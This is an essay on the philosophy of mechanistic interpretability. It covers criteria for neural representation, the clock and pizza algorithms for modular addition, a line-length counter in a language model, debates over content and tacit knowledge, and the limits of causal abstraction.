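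In Harding's setting, a system S performs a task D, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The earlier layers turn an input s into a list of activations h(s), and the later layers turn h(s) into an output. The candidate vehicle is h(D), the whole pattern of activations across the task's inputs, because a single list carries information only relative to some way of decoding it. The pattern represents a property Z, such as whether the photograph shows a dog, if it meets three criteria:

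1. Information: h(D) carries information about Z.
2. Use: S uses this information to perform D.
3. Misrepresentation: for some input s, h(s) could at least in principle misrepresent Z.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt the same criteria in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Harding regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

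To test whether the activations h(s) carry information about Z, researchers train a probe to predict Z from h(s) and test it on held-out inputs. This information is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. The probe's average loss can't be lower than H(Z|h), so H(Z) minus the loss is a lower bound on the information.

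Suppose researchers test the classifier on 1,000 new photographs. Half show dogs, half show something fluffy, and the two properties are both present or both absent in 90% of the photographs. Before anyone looks at the activations, the uncertainty about each property is 1 bit, as for a coin toss. If a probe for *dog* is right 95% of the time and gives each answer with 95% confidence, its loss is about 0.29 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.71 bits about dogs. If a probe for *fluffy* does equally well, they carry at least 0.71 bits about fluffiness too. The information test therefore can't establish which property the activations represent. A dog probe that used only fluffiness would be right just 90% of the time, though, so the activations do carry some further information about dogs.

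The next test is whether the network uses the information about Z. Researchers intervene on the activations using what Harding calls ablation, which must make every plausible probe for Z less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for all other properties almost unchanged. The plausible probes stand in for the later layers because we don't know how those layers decode the activations. The network uses the information about Z if ablation makes its output worse in the way we would expect. For instance, Harding considers a language model that has to continue "the man with the children". If ablation removes information about whether the subject is singular, the model's probabilities for "is" and "are" should move closer together. A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence that the model had used that information.

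In a small invented version of the classifier, the relevant layer has two activations. The dog probe has weights (1, 0) and the fluffy probe has weights (0.8, 0.6). Each probe converts its reading r into a probability using 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), so a reading of 3 means a 95% probability of yes, 0 means 50% and −3 means 5%. A fluffy dog produces the activations (3, 1), which give a reading of 3 on both probes. The researchers don't know that the later layers use only the fluffy reading and convert it into the probability of "dog" with the same formula.

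| State of the layer | Activations | Dog reading | Fluffy reading | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | (3, 1) | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| Ablate *dog* | (0, 5) | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| Ablate *fluffy* | (3, −4) | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| Null-space projection for *dog* | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 65% |

Ablating *dog* has no effect on the output, but after ablating *fluffy*, the output favors no answer. The network therefore uses the information about fluffiness and not the information about dogs, even though the dog probe is 95% accurate.

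In the misrepresentation test, researchers change the state so that the probes' predictions for Z move towards the true answer, again without disturbing other properties, and see whether the output improves. Suppose a badly lit photograph of a fluffy dog gives a dog reading of 3 but a fluffy reading of −2, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 12%. Correcting the fluffy reading to 3 raises this to 95%, so the state had misrepresented the photograph's fluffiness. A hairless dog might give a dog reading of 3 and a fluffy reading of −3, and the network would give "dog" only 5%. Here the state is right about both properties, and the error arises because the later layers use fluffiness to answer a question about dogs.

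Harding includes misrepresentation as a condition because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same information condition but drops the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. Without that condition, the classifier's state would still qualify as representing *fluffy* but not *dog*. But we would lose one way to tell whether the badly lit dog and the hairless dog reveal the same fault.

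### Why null-space projection cannot separate the contents

The last row of the table shows iterative null-space projection, a method that researchers have used. It trains a linear probe for a property, removes the part of the activations that the probe relies on, and repeats until new probes fail. In the invented classifier, the first step sets the first activation to zero. The dog reading falls to 0 as intended, but the fluffy reading also falls, from 3 to 0.6, because both probes use the first activation. The probability of "dog" drops from 95% to 65%. A researcher who ran only this experiment would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network uses information about dogs.

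Harding's argument is a general version of this. Removing one property can change a probe's prediction about another when the two probes rely on overlapping parts of the activation space, and some overlap is guaranteed if there are more properties than dimensions. Projection also removes more than it needs to, because ablation only has to reduce the information about a property, while projection removes everything that linear probes can find. It may still miss information that a non-linear probe could recover. Harding still thinks projection can provide coarse evidence, but suggests a more selective method that adjusts the activations in small steps and penalises any change in the predictions about other properties.

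Even a selective method can protect only the properties that researchers think to include. Harding expects some relevant properties to be "alien", meaning that they do not at first reduce to existing concepts, and mentions ways of searching for them in the geometry of the activation space. If two properties are so closely correlated in the training data that no intervention can separate them, there may be no fact about which one the state represents. The original training photographs, in which every dog was fluffy and nothing else was, might have produced such a state.

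None of the criteria involves a reader, but testing them requires labels. Someone or something has to sort the inputs into those with Z and those without before a probe can learn the difference. A state could therefore meet all three criteria for a property nobody had thought of, and nobody would have tested it.

### Borrowed meaning

Some philosophers would object that the classifier's states have only the meaning that people give them. The mathematical symbol ">" means *greater than* because people introduced it to mean that and still use it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, in contrast to the original intentionality they usually attribute to thoughts. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) raises a similar question about a thermometer. A rock and a thermometer both convey information, but only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature.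 It isn't obvious whether the thermometer represents temperature in itself or only for somebody who looks at it.

The usual reply is that a network contains its own user. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) holds that the way other monkeys respond to a monkey's alarm call determines what the call means. The user can also be part of an animal. Robins and De Brigard describe neurons in a cat's visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles. The cat's motor system uses the neurons' signals to adjust its movements, and in strange lighting it may move the cat as if a line were at a different angle. The classifier's later layers use its middle layers in the same way, turning their state into an answer whether or not an engineer examines it. The column of liquid in a thermometer has no comparable user unless a person looks at it.

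This reply doesn't show that the classifier's meaning is fully original. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of original intentionality would be circular if it appealed to functions that depend on anyone's intentions. The classifier's functions do, since the engineers wanted it to find dogs and chose the labels. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* raises the further concern that networks learn from texts and photographs that people made, and may represent only human representations of the world. Harding sets this issue aside by treating the task as given and asking what the network represents relative to it. Her criteria can therefore show that the state represents fluffiness for this task, but not whether the meaning is borrowed.

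An internal state can get its meaning from people even if nobody reads it. A network's engineers decide what its output should track, but they don't assign a meaning to the state in the middle layer, and they may not know that it exists. Similarly, shepherds have bred sheepdogs for their own purposes for centuries. A sheepdog's ability to notice a straying lamb owes something to those purposes, but it doesn't depend on shepherds knowing about neurons.

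### Is a network like an undeciphered script?

Nobody has deciphered Linear A, an ancient Cretan script, but most people would say that its tablets mean something. Scribes could once read them, however, and identical marks left by worms in wet clay would have meant nothing. The example is therefore consistent with the view that a network's states have only the meaning that people give them.

The classifier's state is more like a part of a machine than a sign on a Linear A tablet, in that later parts of the network depend on it. Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* discusses the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships. Researchers who study its gears describe one part, a pin that moves in a slot, as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. Without that part, the device would give wrong results, whereas scratching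 a sign off the tablet would leave the rest of the tablet unchanged.

Richmond himself uses the example to argue that when researchers describe parts of the mechanism as representing astronomical relationships, they can use what they know about the sky as a model of how the gears work. In his view, it doesn't matter for this purpose whether the mechanism really represents the moon. Frances Egan takes the related position that content is a gloss researchers add to a computational explanation. If they are right, the success of such descriptions is not evidence that the gears have contents of their own. The mechanism also had a designer, who presumably knew what the pin and slot were for.

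Nobody designed the frog's visual system, and it guided frogs' tongues for millions of years before any neuroscientist recorded its signals. If those signals already represented food, or small dark moving things, then a state can have content that no one has ever read. An interpretationist can agree, as long as content depends on what an ideal interpreter would say rather than on an actual reader. This example doesn't prove that the classifier's states have content, since training may not give a network the kind of functions that natural selection gave the frog. But anyone who denies that they have content must point to some such difference, and can't rely on nobody having read them.

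## Can a feature be explained by what it computes?

The frog's visual signals worked for millions of years without anyone interpreting them. A researcher might likewise find out exactly what a state does and still have no label for it. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a loop counter in a computer program. Suppose a program adds up five prices by repeating the instruction "add the next price to the total". A counter starts at 0, goes up by 1 after each repetition and stops the program when it reaches 5. The counter doesn't correspond to the input (the prices) or the output (the total), but anyone who has read the program would understand what it does.

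Suppose a network contained such a counter, and researchers tried to label it by collecting the inputs on which it reached 3. Every list of five prices would qualify, so comparing the lists would not show them what the counter does. Smith argues that a variable like this makes sense only to someone who understands the program around it. He does not report finding one in a language model, but he thinks it would be somewhat surprising if every variable in a model matched something in its input or output.

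### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, 3 + 5 is 1, because the count passes 6 and starts again at 0. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, have attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, and layers of ordinary neurons. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those pairs right and most of the others wrong, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The network had evidently acquired a general method, and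 Nanda and colleagues set out to find it.

The method they described uses sines and cosines, and the seven-hour clock is small enough to work through by hand. The network first turns each number n into a point on a circle, (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)). The number 3 becomes (−0.90, 0.43) and the number 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). It then combines the two points using the identities for the sum of two angles:

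cos(2π·8/7) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

sin(2π·8/7) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78

This point represents both 8 and 1, since eight sevenths of a turn ends in the same place as one seventh. A full turn around the circle has the same effect as subtracting 7, so the network doesn't need a separate step for it.

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c the score cos(2π(8 − c)/7). It can compute this score by multiplying the two numbers above by cos(2πc/7) and sin(2πc/7) and adding the results. The score is 1 at c = 1 and at most about 0.62 for every other c, so the network outputs 1.

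With only one circle on a 113-hour clock, the answers on either side of the right one would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score to tell them apart reliably. The network therefore uses several circles. On the circle with frequency k, each number is k steps further round than the one before. The table gives the scores for 3 + 5 on the seven-hour clock with frequencies 1 and 2.

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
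|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The waves all peak together only at the right answer, so adding them increases its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the two adjacent answers would each score about −2.

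These features would be difficult to label from examples. The cosine at frequency 14 is largest for 0, followed by 8 and 105, then 16 and 97. Someone might guess "multiples of 8" from that list, but that doesn't fit 97 or 105. The formula accounts for all five numbers. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14 steps around a circle of 113 points, so adding 8 moves it 112 steps, one short of a full turn. Adding or subtracting 8 therefore leads to a neighbouring point, and subtracting 8 from 0 gives 105 because the numbers wrap around at 113.

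The features are readable in one sense, since anyone who knows some trigonometry can read the formula. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) even describes the idea in plain words, as representing numbers by rotations and composing the rotations. But those words describe the whole procedure. An accurate label for one of its states, such as "cosine of the input at frequency 14", would mean very little to a reader who didn't know what the network did with the cosine afterwards.

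### How well the formula held up

A formula can fail in more ways than a label can, because it predicts numbers. The 113-hour network gives 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, or about 1.4 million scores. Nanda and colleagues fitted these scores with a sum of five cosine waves, one for each frequency, adjusting only five numbers. The fit explained 95% of the variation. When they replaced the network's scores with the fitted ones, the loss on unseen pairs went down.

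They found the same waves inside the network. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a simple expression in sines and cosines of one frequency mostly reproduced the activations. Replacing those activations with the expressions raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Ten directions in the neurons' activation space, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, contained the information used to produce the output. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing only them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

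They also removed frequencies from the output scores one at a time. Removing any of the five badly hurt the network's performance, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, presumably because the rest was left over from imperfect training.

The account was based on the finished network, but it also helped explain how the network had learned. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could measure how much it had depended on them at earlier stages of training. The circles began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data. The network's accuracy on unseen pairs improved suddenly much later, as it lost what it had memorised. A list of labels for the finished network's neurons would not have made this measurement possible.

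### What later work revised

Later researchers kept the circles but gave a different account of how the network gets from them to the scores. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the procedure above the clock algorithm and found that a similar transformer, with fixed instead of learned attention, averaged the two points. For 3 and 5 on the seven-hour clock, the average is (−0.56, −0.27), which lies inside the circle at an angle of about 206°, half the angle for 8. The network then doubles the angle, which gives the point for 1. Zhong and colleagues named this the pizza algorithm because the averages for each answer fall into a pair of opposite slices.

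The two algorithms give the same answers but different scores. The average of two points on a circle is closer to the centre when the points are further apart, so the pizza algorithm multiplies every score by |cos(π(a − b)/7)| on the seven-hour clock, where 4 + 4 and 2 + 6 both make 1. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, but the pizza algorithm gives it 1 for 4 + 4 and 0.22 for 2 + 6. In the network with fixed attention, Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time and compared the formulas with the scores. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. A formula may explain three quarters of the variation in a network's scores and still describe the wrong algorithm.

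Nanda and colleagues also hadn't explained how the layer of ReLU neurons turned its inputs into its outputs, though they had described both. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for pizza networks. Each neuron in effect contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles together approximate the whole area, as in the school textbook method for estimating an integral. That area is proportional to the score the network needs.

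Yip and colleagues judged their explanation by a standard that doesn't involve human readers, which Gross and colleagues had formalised earlier in 2024. Under this standard, a list of a layer's outputs for every possible input shows no understanding of the layer. An explanation has to be shorter than that list, as measured by how much computation it takes to prove that the layer behaves as the explanation implies. With the integral, Yip and colleagues could prove a limit on the layer's error without trying every pair of numbers.

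Two further papers, from overlapping groups, question whether the clock and the pizza are different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They grouped the neurons by frequency and plotted each group together instead of examining single neurons. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the best-known functional explanation in the field passed every test described above and was correct about the circles and the final scores, but was wrong about a step in between.

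McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give one higher-level description of all these networks. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number down to a set, and only 10 is in both sets. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, such as 97, 105, 0, 8 and 16 for frequency 14. Because 113 is prime, these sets can't correspond to exact remainders, so McCracken and colleagues call them approximate. The description also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the clock's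 size, and their measurements agreed.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circles a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but researchers disagree about the right level of description and the details of one step. Such disagreements are familiar in biology too.

Features that look unreadable may become clear under a different analysis, as happened with networks trained to multiply on a clock. Researchers first analysed these networks with the mathematical tools used for addition. They found that the networks used nearly all the frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the choice of tools. On a seven-hour clock, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 5 is 3⁵, because 3⁵ = 243 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7. To multiply 3 by 5, we can add the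 exponents 1 and 5 to get 3⁶, which leaves remainder 1, as does 15. When the paper's analysis arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the same network's features became few and clear, and they showed that it was adding on a circle.

### A counter inside a language model

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, took a similar approach to a network far more complex than those that only do arithmetic. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic language model with millions of features, and found something close to Smith's counter. They looked at how the model determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only code numbers for tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and these numbers don't show how many characters each token has.

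In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, each line has room for 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit. To predict the line break, the model has to track the characters so far, work out the line width, subtract, and compare the difference with the length of the next word. The researchers found internal states that represent each of these quantities.

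Researchers found ten features that track the number of characters so far in a line. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges overlap. The ten features are points along a single curve, which winds through a six-dimensional part of the model's activation space as the count rises. A similar curve represents the line width. Certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that they line up when the count is slightly below the width, which signals that the end of the line is near. Several heads do this at different distances, because one head's output alone does not distinguish, for example, 5 remaining characters from 17.

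Interventions supported the account. Removing the six dimensions seriously worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the pattern for 42 characters with the pattern for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also used the account to construct an illusion. Some of the heads that normally attend to the start of the line also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and those with the largest effects came mainly from code.

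For the argument about labels, it matters that Gurnee and colleagues identified the features' function first and got a good label from it. When they initially looked through passages that activated the features, they saw dozens of features that were "vaguely about newlines". They could not tell them apart until they tested them on artificial text with known line widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found features with similar activation patterns in publicly available models, and reports that automatically generated labels for them often sounded plausible but missed their role in tracking position. T-Tech's evidence that the models use these features is weaker, since it rests on correlations.

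A state's effect on the model's output can also change while its relation to the text stays much the same. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer as it learns to predict line breaks. Early in training, removing the part of the activation space that later holds the character count has no effect on the predictions. That part's influence grows as the curve forms.

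The character count differs from a loop counter in that it is a fact about the text that anyone could check, even though Gurnee and colleagues say it is "not explicit" in the model's input or output. Once they had found its role, they could state its content in a few words. Smith's counter would have a role but no such content. Nobody has yet described such a counter in a language model in comparable detail, so the strongest case for function without content remains hypothetical.

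### Is content only a gloss?

If a formula explains how a network adds, why also say that its states represent numbers? Egan's view that content is a gloss was developed for neuroscience, but it fits this question well. Heemskerk (2025) sets out Egan's argument in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* to reply to it.

Egan uses the term "theory proper" for the part of a science that is sufficient to explain a capacity. In computational neuroscience, it includes the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and the regular correlations between internal states and things in the environment. Content would belong in the theory proper only if scientists used it to tell one kind of state from another, and if some natural relation, rather than the scientists' convenience, determined what the content is.

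Egan thinks content fails both. David Marr's theory of vision identifies edge-detecting cells by the mathematical operation they perform, which sharpens gradual changes in brightness. In different surroundings, we might say that the cells represented something else, even though the operation was the same. As for convenience, a region of the brain that responds to faces also responds to face-like shapes and to two dots above a curved line. Egan thinks scientists say that it represents faces because faces are what their readers want to know about. She considers such descriptions indispensable for communication but not part of the explanation.

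The seven-hour clock example supports her. If we rename the inputs after the days of the week, with Sunday as 0, the network's result 3 + 5 = 1 now means that five days after Wednesday is Monday. The network's weights, activations and scores stay the same, as does every step of the explanation. Whether a state represents the number 3 or Wednesday makes no difference to what the network does.

Heemskerk accepts Egan's two tests and argues that content sometimes passes them. He proposes that a change in content counts as a real change in the system if it affects what the system does at the task or how it does it. His main example is Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition. He argues that the researchers distinguished representational states by their contents, and that what the brain could encode and decode determined those contents, regardless of how readers might have preferred to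 describe them. He does not claim that every use of "represents" in neuroscience meets this standard.

His proposal has a different implication for another change to the clock. Suppose we swap only the states for 3 and 4, so that the network turns 3 into the point that used to belong to 4. Given 3 + 5, the network now computes 4 + 5 and outputs 2. Performance therefore depends on which number a state stands for, but not on whether we think of the numbers as days. This isn't a matter of convenience, because the later layers process the state as an angle however anyone describes it.

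Egan can reasonably answer that swapping the states changes the correlations between inputs and states, and that she already includes such correlations in the theory proper. But the later layers rely on these correlations, which is close to what Dretske, Shea and others require of content. So the two sides agree on nearly all the facts about this network, and their remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call some of those facts content.

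The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku gives Heemskerk's side more support. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For instance, their early probes targeted a mixture of position and line width, which the model keeps separate. They had to get the contents right before they could tell the states apart, much as Egan's first test requires. Egan could reply that this shows only that content helps researchers make discoveries, and that the finished explanation can do without it. That reply is harder to defend for the "@@" illusion. We can describe what the attention heads do when "@@" appears without mentioning content, but to say that the model miscounted, we have to say what it was counting.

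Neither position requires labels that people can read. If Egan is right, a label helps people follow the explanation but isn't part of it. If Heemskerk is right, content is part of the explanation, but encoding and decoding determine that content without a human reader.

### Knowledge without a vehicle

Egan doubts that contents explain anything, but she accepts that there are states to which scientists attach them. Dennett questioned whether there is always such a state. His "Styles of Mental Representation" criticised the assumption that a system can know or use something only if some part of it stands for that thing. A cell in a spreadsheet and a line in a rule book are explicit representations of this sort. Dennett argued that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that the system is disposed to behave in the right way and its behaviour does not break down further into stored facts and rules.

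Smith uses this idea against what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, which says that everything a network computes consists of operations on directions in its activation space, and that each direction stands for something simple that people can recognise. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would completely describe the network. Smith accepts that many directions stand for recognisable things, but he doubts that all of a network's knowledge takes this form.

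One of his examples is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through continuations. Suppose it prefers one move to another because it looked 200 moves ahead and the positions that followed the first move were better on average. Some part of the program must record which move it chose, but there may be no part that records why, other than the search as a whole. A researcher who looked for the reason among the program's internal states would then have nothing to label.

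Smith's main argument is a regress. Suppose we say that a chess player chooses a move by picturing the board in her mind. We then have to explain how she chooses a move on the imagined board, which is the problem we started with. If we add that she looks up a rule about how knights move, something still has to apply that rule, and a second rule for applying the first would itself have to be applied. Eventually, some part of her must respond correctly without consulting a picture or a rule. Labels for features raise the same problem. If a researcher says that a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature", we still don't know whether the feature responds to the alphabet or to grammar, and the second would be far harder to explain.

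One researcher who read Smith's argument wondered whether anyone could build a small model in which something was represented only tacitly. The modular addition network already seems to be such a model. Some of its activations represent the two numbers and their sum, but in the accounts above, no activation represents the rule that the count starts again after 112. The network follows this rule because its weights place the numbers on circles and combine the points in a particular way. Even a complete list of its labelled activations would not explain how it adds.

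The regress shows that some knowledge must be tacit, but not how much. It is compatible with a network in which every fact has its own labelled direction and only the processing is tacit. Looking back on his argument, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, he asks, how does the feature understand the concept? He now thinks this regress was probably always fatal to any version of the hypothesis that gives each direction a single readable meaning.

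Defenders of the hypothesis can reasonably answer that the feature doesn't have to understand anything, because later layers only have to respond to it in the right way. But they are then explaining the feature by its functional role and not by its label, so they concede Smith's more general claim that functions give representations their meaning, not the other way round. Smith thinks it is easier to defend the more modest hypothesis that directions are the network's main internal format, whether or not they mean anything to people, though he is sceptical of that too.

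Another reply was that the dispute might be impossible to settle. If researchers fail to interpret part of a network, the strong hypothesis may be false, or the network may consist entirely of directions whose contents people can't understand, and existing methods may be unable to tell which. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function that didn't fit into separate directions would count against the hypothesis, and he pointed to published examples of features that need more than one dimension. He also expected that a determined defender could make the hypothesis fit these examples by adding enough complications.

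The character counter illustrates both points. Gurnee and colleagues can describe it as ten features or as one curve, and they consider both descriptions correct. But with features they have to describe many small interactions between the count, the line width and the space remaining, whereas with curves they can say that an attention head rotates one curve against another. The description in terms of features makes a simple computation hard to see, and they call its added complexity a "complexity tax".

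Someone else suggested that a transformer's layers of ReLU neurons were an obvious counterexample, since they do more than add directions together. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but added that, under the theory of superposition, such layers might still approximate operations on directions, with the rest being something like noise. Yip and colleagues' work on the pizza networks gives one of the few detailed explanations of such a layer. Their explanation is an integral over the whole group of neurons and doesn't label each neuron separately.

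Tacit knowledge matters in practice because some researchers hope to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking for dangerous ones. Smith points out that bacteria pursue survival and reproduction effectively although nothing inside them represents either as a goal. A model could likewise pursue a goal through many separate dispositions that together promote it. Researchers could then label every feature correctly and still not find the goal among them.

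## Are causal tests enough?

The clock account of modular addition passed several causal tests, but later researchers concluded that it got an intermediate step wrong. The theory of causal abstraction offers a more demanding test, which compares the effects of interventions on a network with the effects of interventions on a simpler algorithm. The algorithm counts as a correct description only if the effects match.

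### Swapping part of a computation

The usual example is a puzzle called the hierarchical equality task. The input is a row of four objects, and the answer is the value of

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄),

which is true if both pairs match or neither does. For A, A, B, C the answer is false, because only the left pair matches. An obvious algorithm compares the left pair, compares the right pair, stores both results and then checks whether they agree.

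An interchange intervention copies one of these stored results from one run into another. If the base input is A, A, B, C and the source input is D, E, F, F, the left result on the source is "no match". When we copy it into the run on the base, where the right result is also "no match", the algorithm answers true. Each input on its own gives false, so the algorithm can't have just repeated the source's answer.

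We can then try the same swap on a network by running it on both inputs, copying the activations that supposedly hold the left result from one run into the other, and checking whether the network also outputs true. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps where the network's output matches the prediction. If 970 out of 1,000 match, the accuracy is 97%. Guessing would give about 50%, since there are only two possible answers.

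For the algorithm to be an exact abstraction of the network, the match has to hold for every input x and every intervention I:

τ(N_I(x)) = A_τ(I)(τ(x)).

Here N_I is the network with the intervention, and τ translates the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's. We should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm.

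We use the alignment map to choose which activations to copy in a swap, and a bad map can make a correct algorithm look wrong. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that answers true only if both of its inputs are 1. The network's two neurons have activations h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it answers true if their sum is above 1.8.

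Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). An algorithm that stores the two inputs separately will answer true once we copy x₁ from the source. If we assume that the first neuron holds x₁ and copy its activation, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers false. But the neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, swap the first coordinate and rotate them forward again, they become 0.60 and 1.28. The sum is 1.88, and the network answers true, as the algorithm does.

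Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, finds such rotations automatically. It keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the rotation so that as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the resulting accuracy to measure how faithful an algorithm is to a network. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applies causal abstraction to the language model Alpaca, notes that an algorithm is a faithful interpretation only relative to a particular alignment.

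The method did well on the hierarchical equality task. Geiger and colleagues trained their network in the ordinary way and didn't know what it would learn, whereas *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a network whose weights researchers set by hand to carry out the obvious algorithm. With 16 neurons in each layer of the trained network, the best rotation of the first layer gave an accuracy of 100%. No alignment with unrotated neurons did better than 73%.

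They also tested an algorithm that stores only the first object and does all the comparing at the end. It gives the same answers as the obvious algorithm on every ordinary input, so the two can't be told apart from the network's answers alone. The swaps did separate them, because this algorithm's accuracy never rose above 55%. Finally, they tried to work out which object came first from the part of the first layer that held the left result. They did no better than chance, which suggests that this part held the result of the comparison and not the objects themselves.

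### Any network and any algorithm

Geiger and colleagues restricted their maps to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. An alignment map can be any function that pairs each activation state with exactly one state in the new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow all such maps, we can align any network with any algorithm for the same task, with an accuracy of 100%. The proof makes five assumptions:

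1. We could list the possible inputs one after another, as we could with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
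5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. They also checked a small trained network on 1.28 million inputs and found that no two produced the same activations. The third assumption can fail in some language models, though they think it usually holds in practice.

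The proof constructs a map that carries out the algorithm itself. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and we number the states that ordinary inputs produce. If A, A, B, C produces state 17 and D, E, F, F produces state 42, the map rewrites these states as (17, 17, 17) and (42, 42, 42). We assign the first coordinate to the left pair's result and the second to the right pair's result, and keep the third as a spare. No other input produces state 17, so we can identify the input's objects from the number 17 and therefore determine whether either pair matched.

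Now we import the left result from the source, which gives (42, 17, 17). No ordinary input produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it stands for. Looking up 42 shows that the left pair didn't match, and looking up 17 shows that the right pair didn't either, so the algorithm would answer true. We therefore let the map turn (42, 17, 17) into an unused pattern of activations that makes the later layers answer true. There are always enough such patterns, because any slight change to one gives another. That makes uncountably many patterns, and only countably many combinations need one.

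The network now answers true, which counts as a success in the test. But we compared the objects when we built the map, so the network only had to turn a pattern we chose into an answer. If we looked up the first object instead of the left result, we could align the same network just as perfectly with the algorithm that stores the first object. With an unrestricted map, we can't tell from perfect accuracy which of the two algorithms the network uses.

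Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988. He argued that an ordinary object like a rock implements every program of a simple kind, if we can pair its physical states with the program's however we like. A common reply was that this pairing covers only what actually happened, whereas a real computer would also have followed the program if its states had been different. Interchange interventions test for this, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that passing the test still isn't enough if we can choose the map freely. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), by Geiger, Harding and Thomas Icard, nevertheless defends causal abstraction as a basis for explaining what a system computes.

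### Aligning networks that have learned nothing

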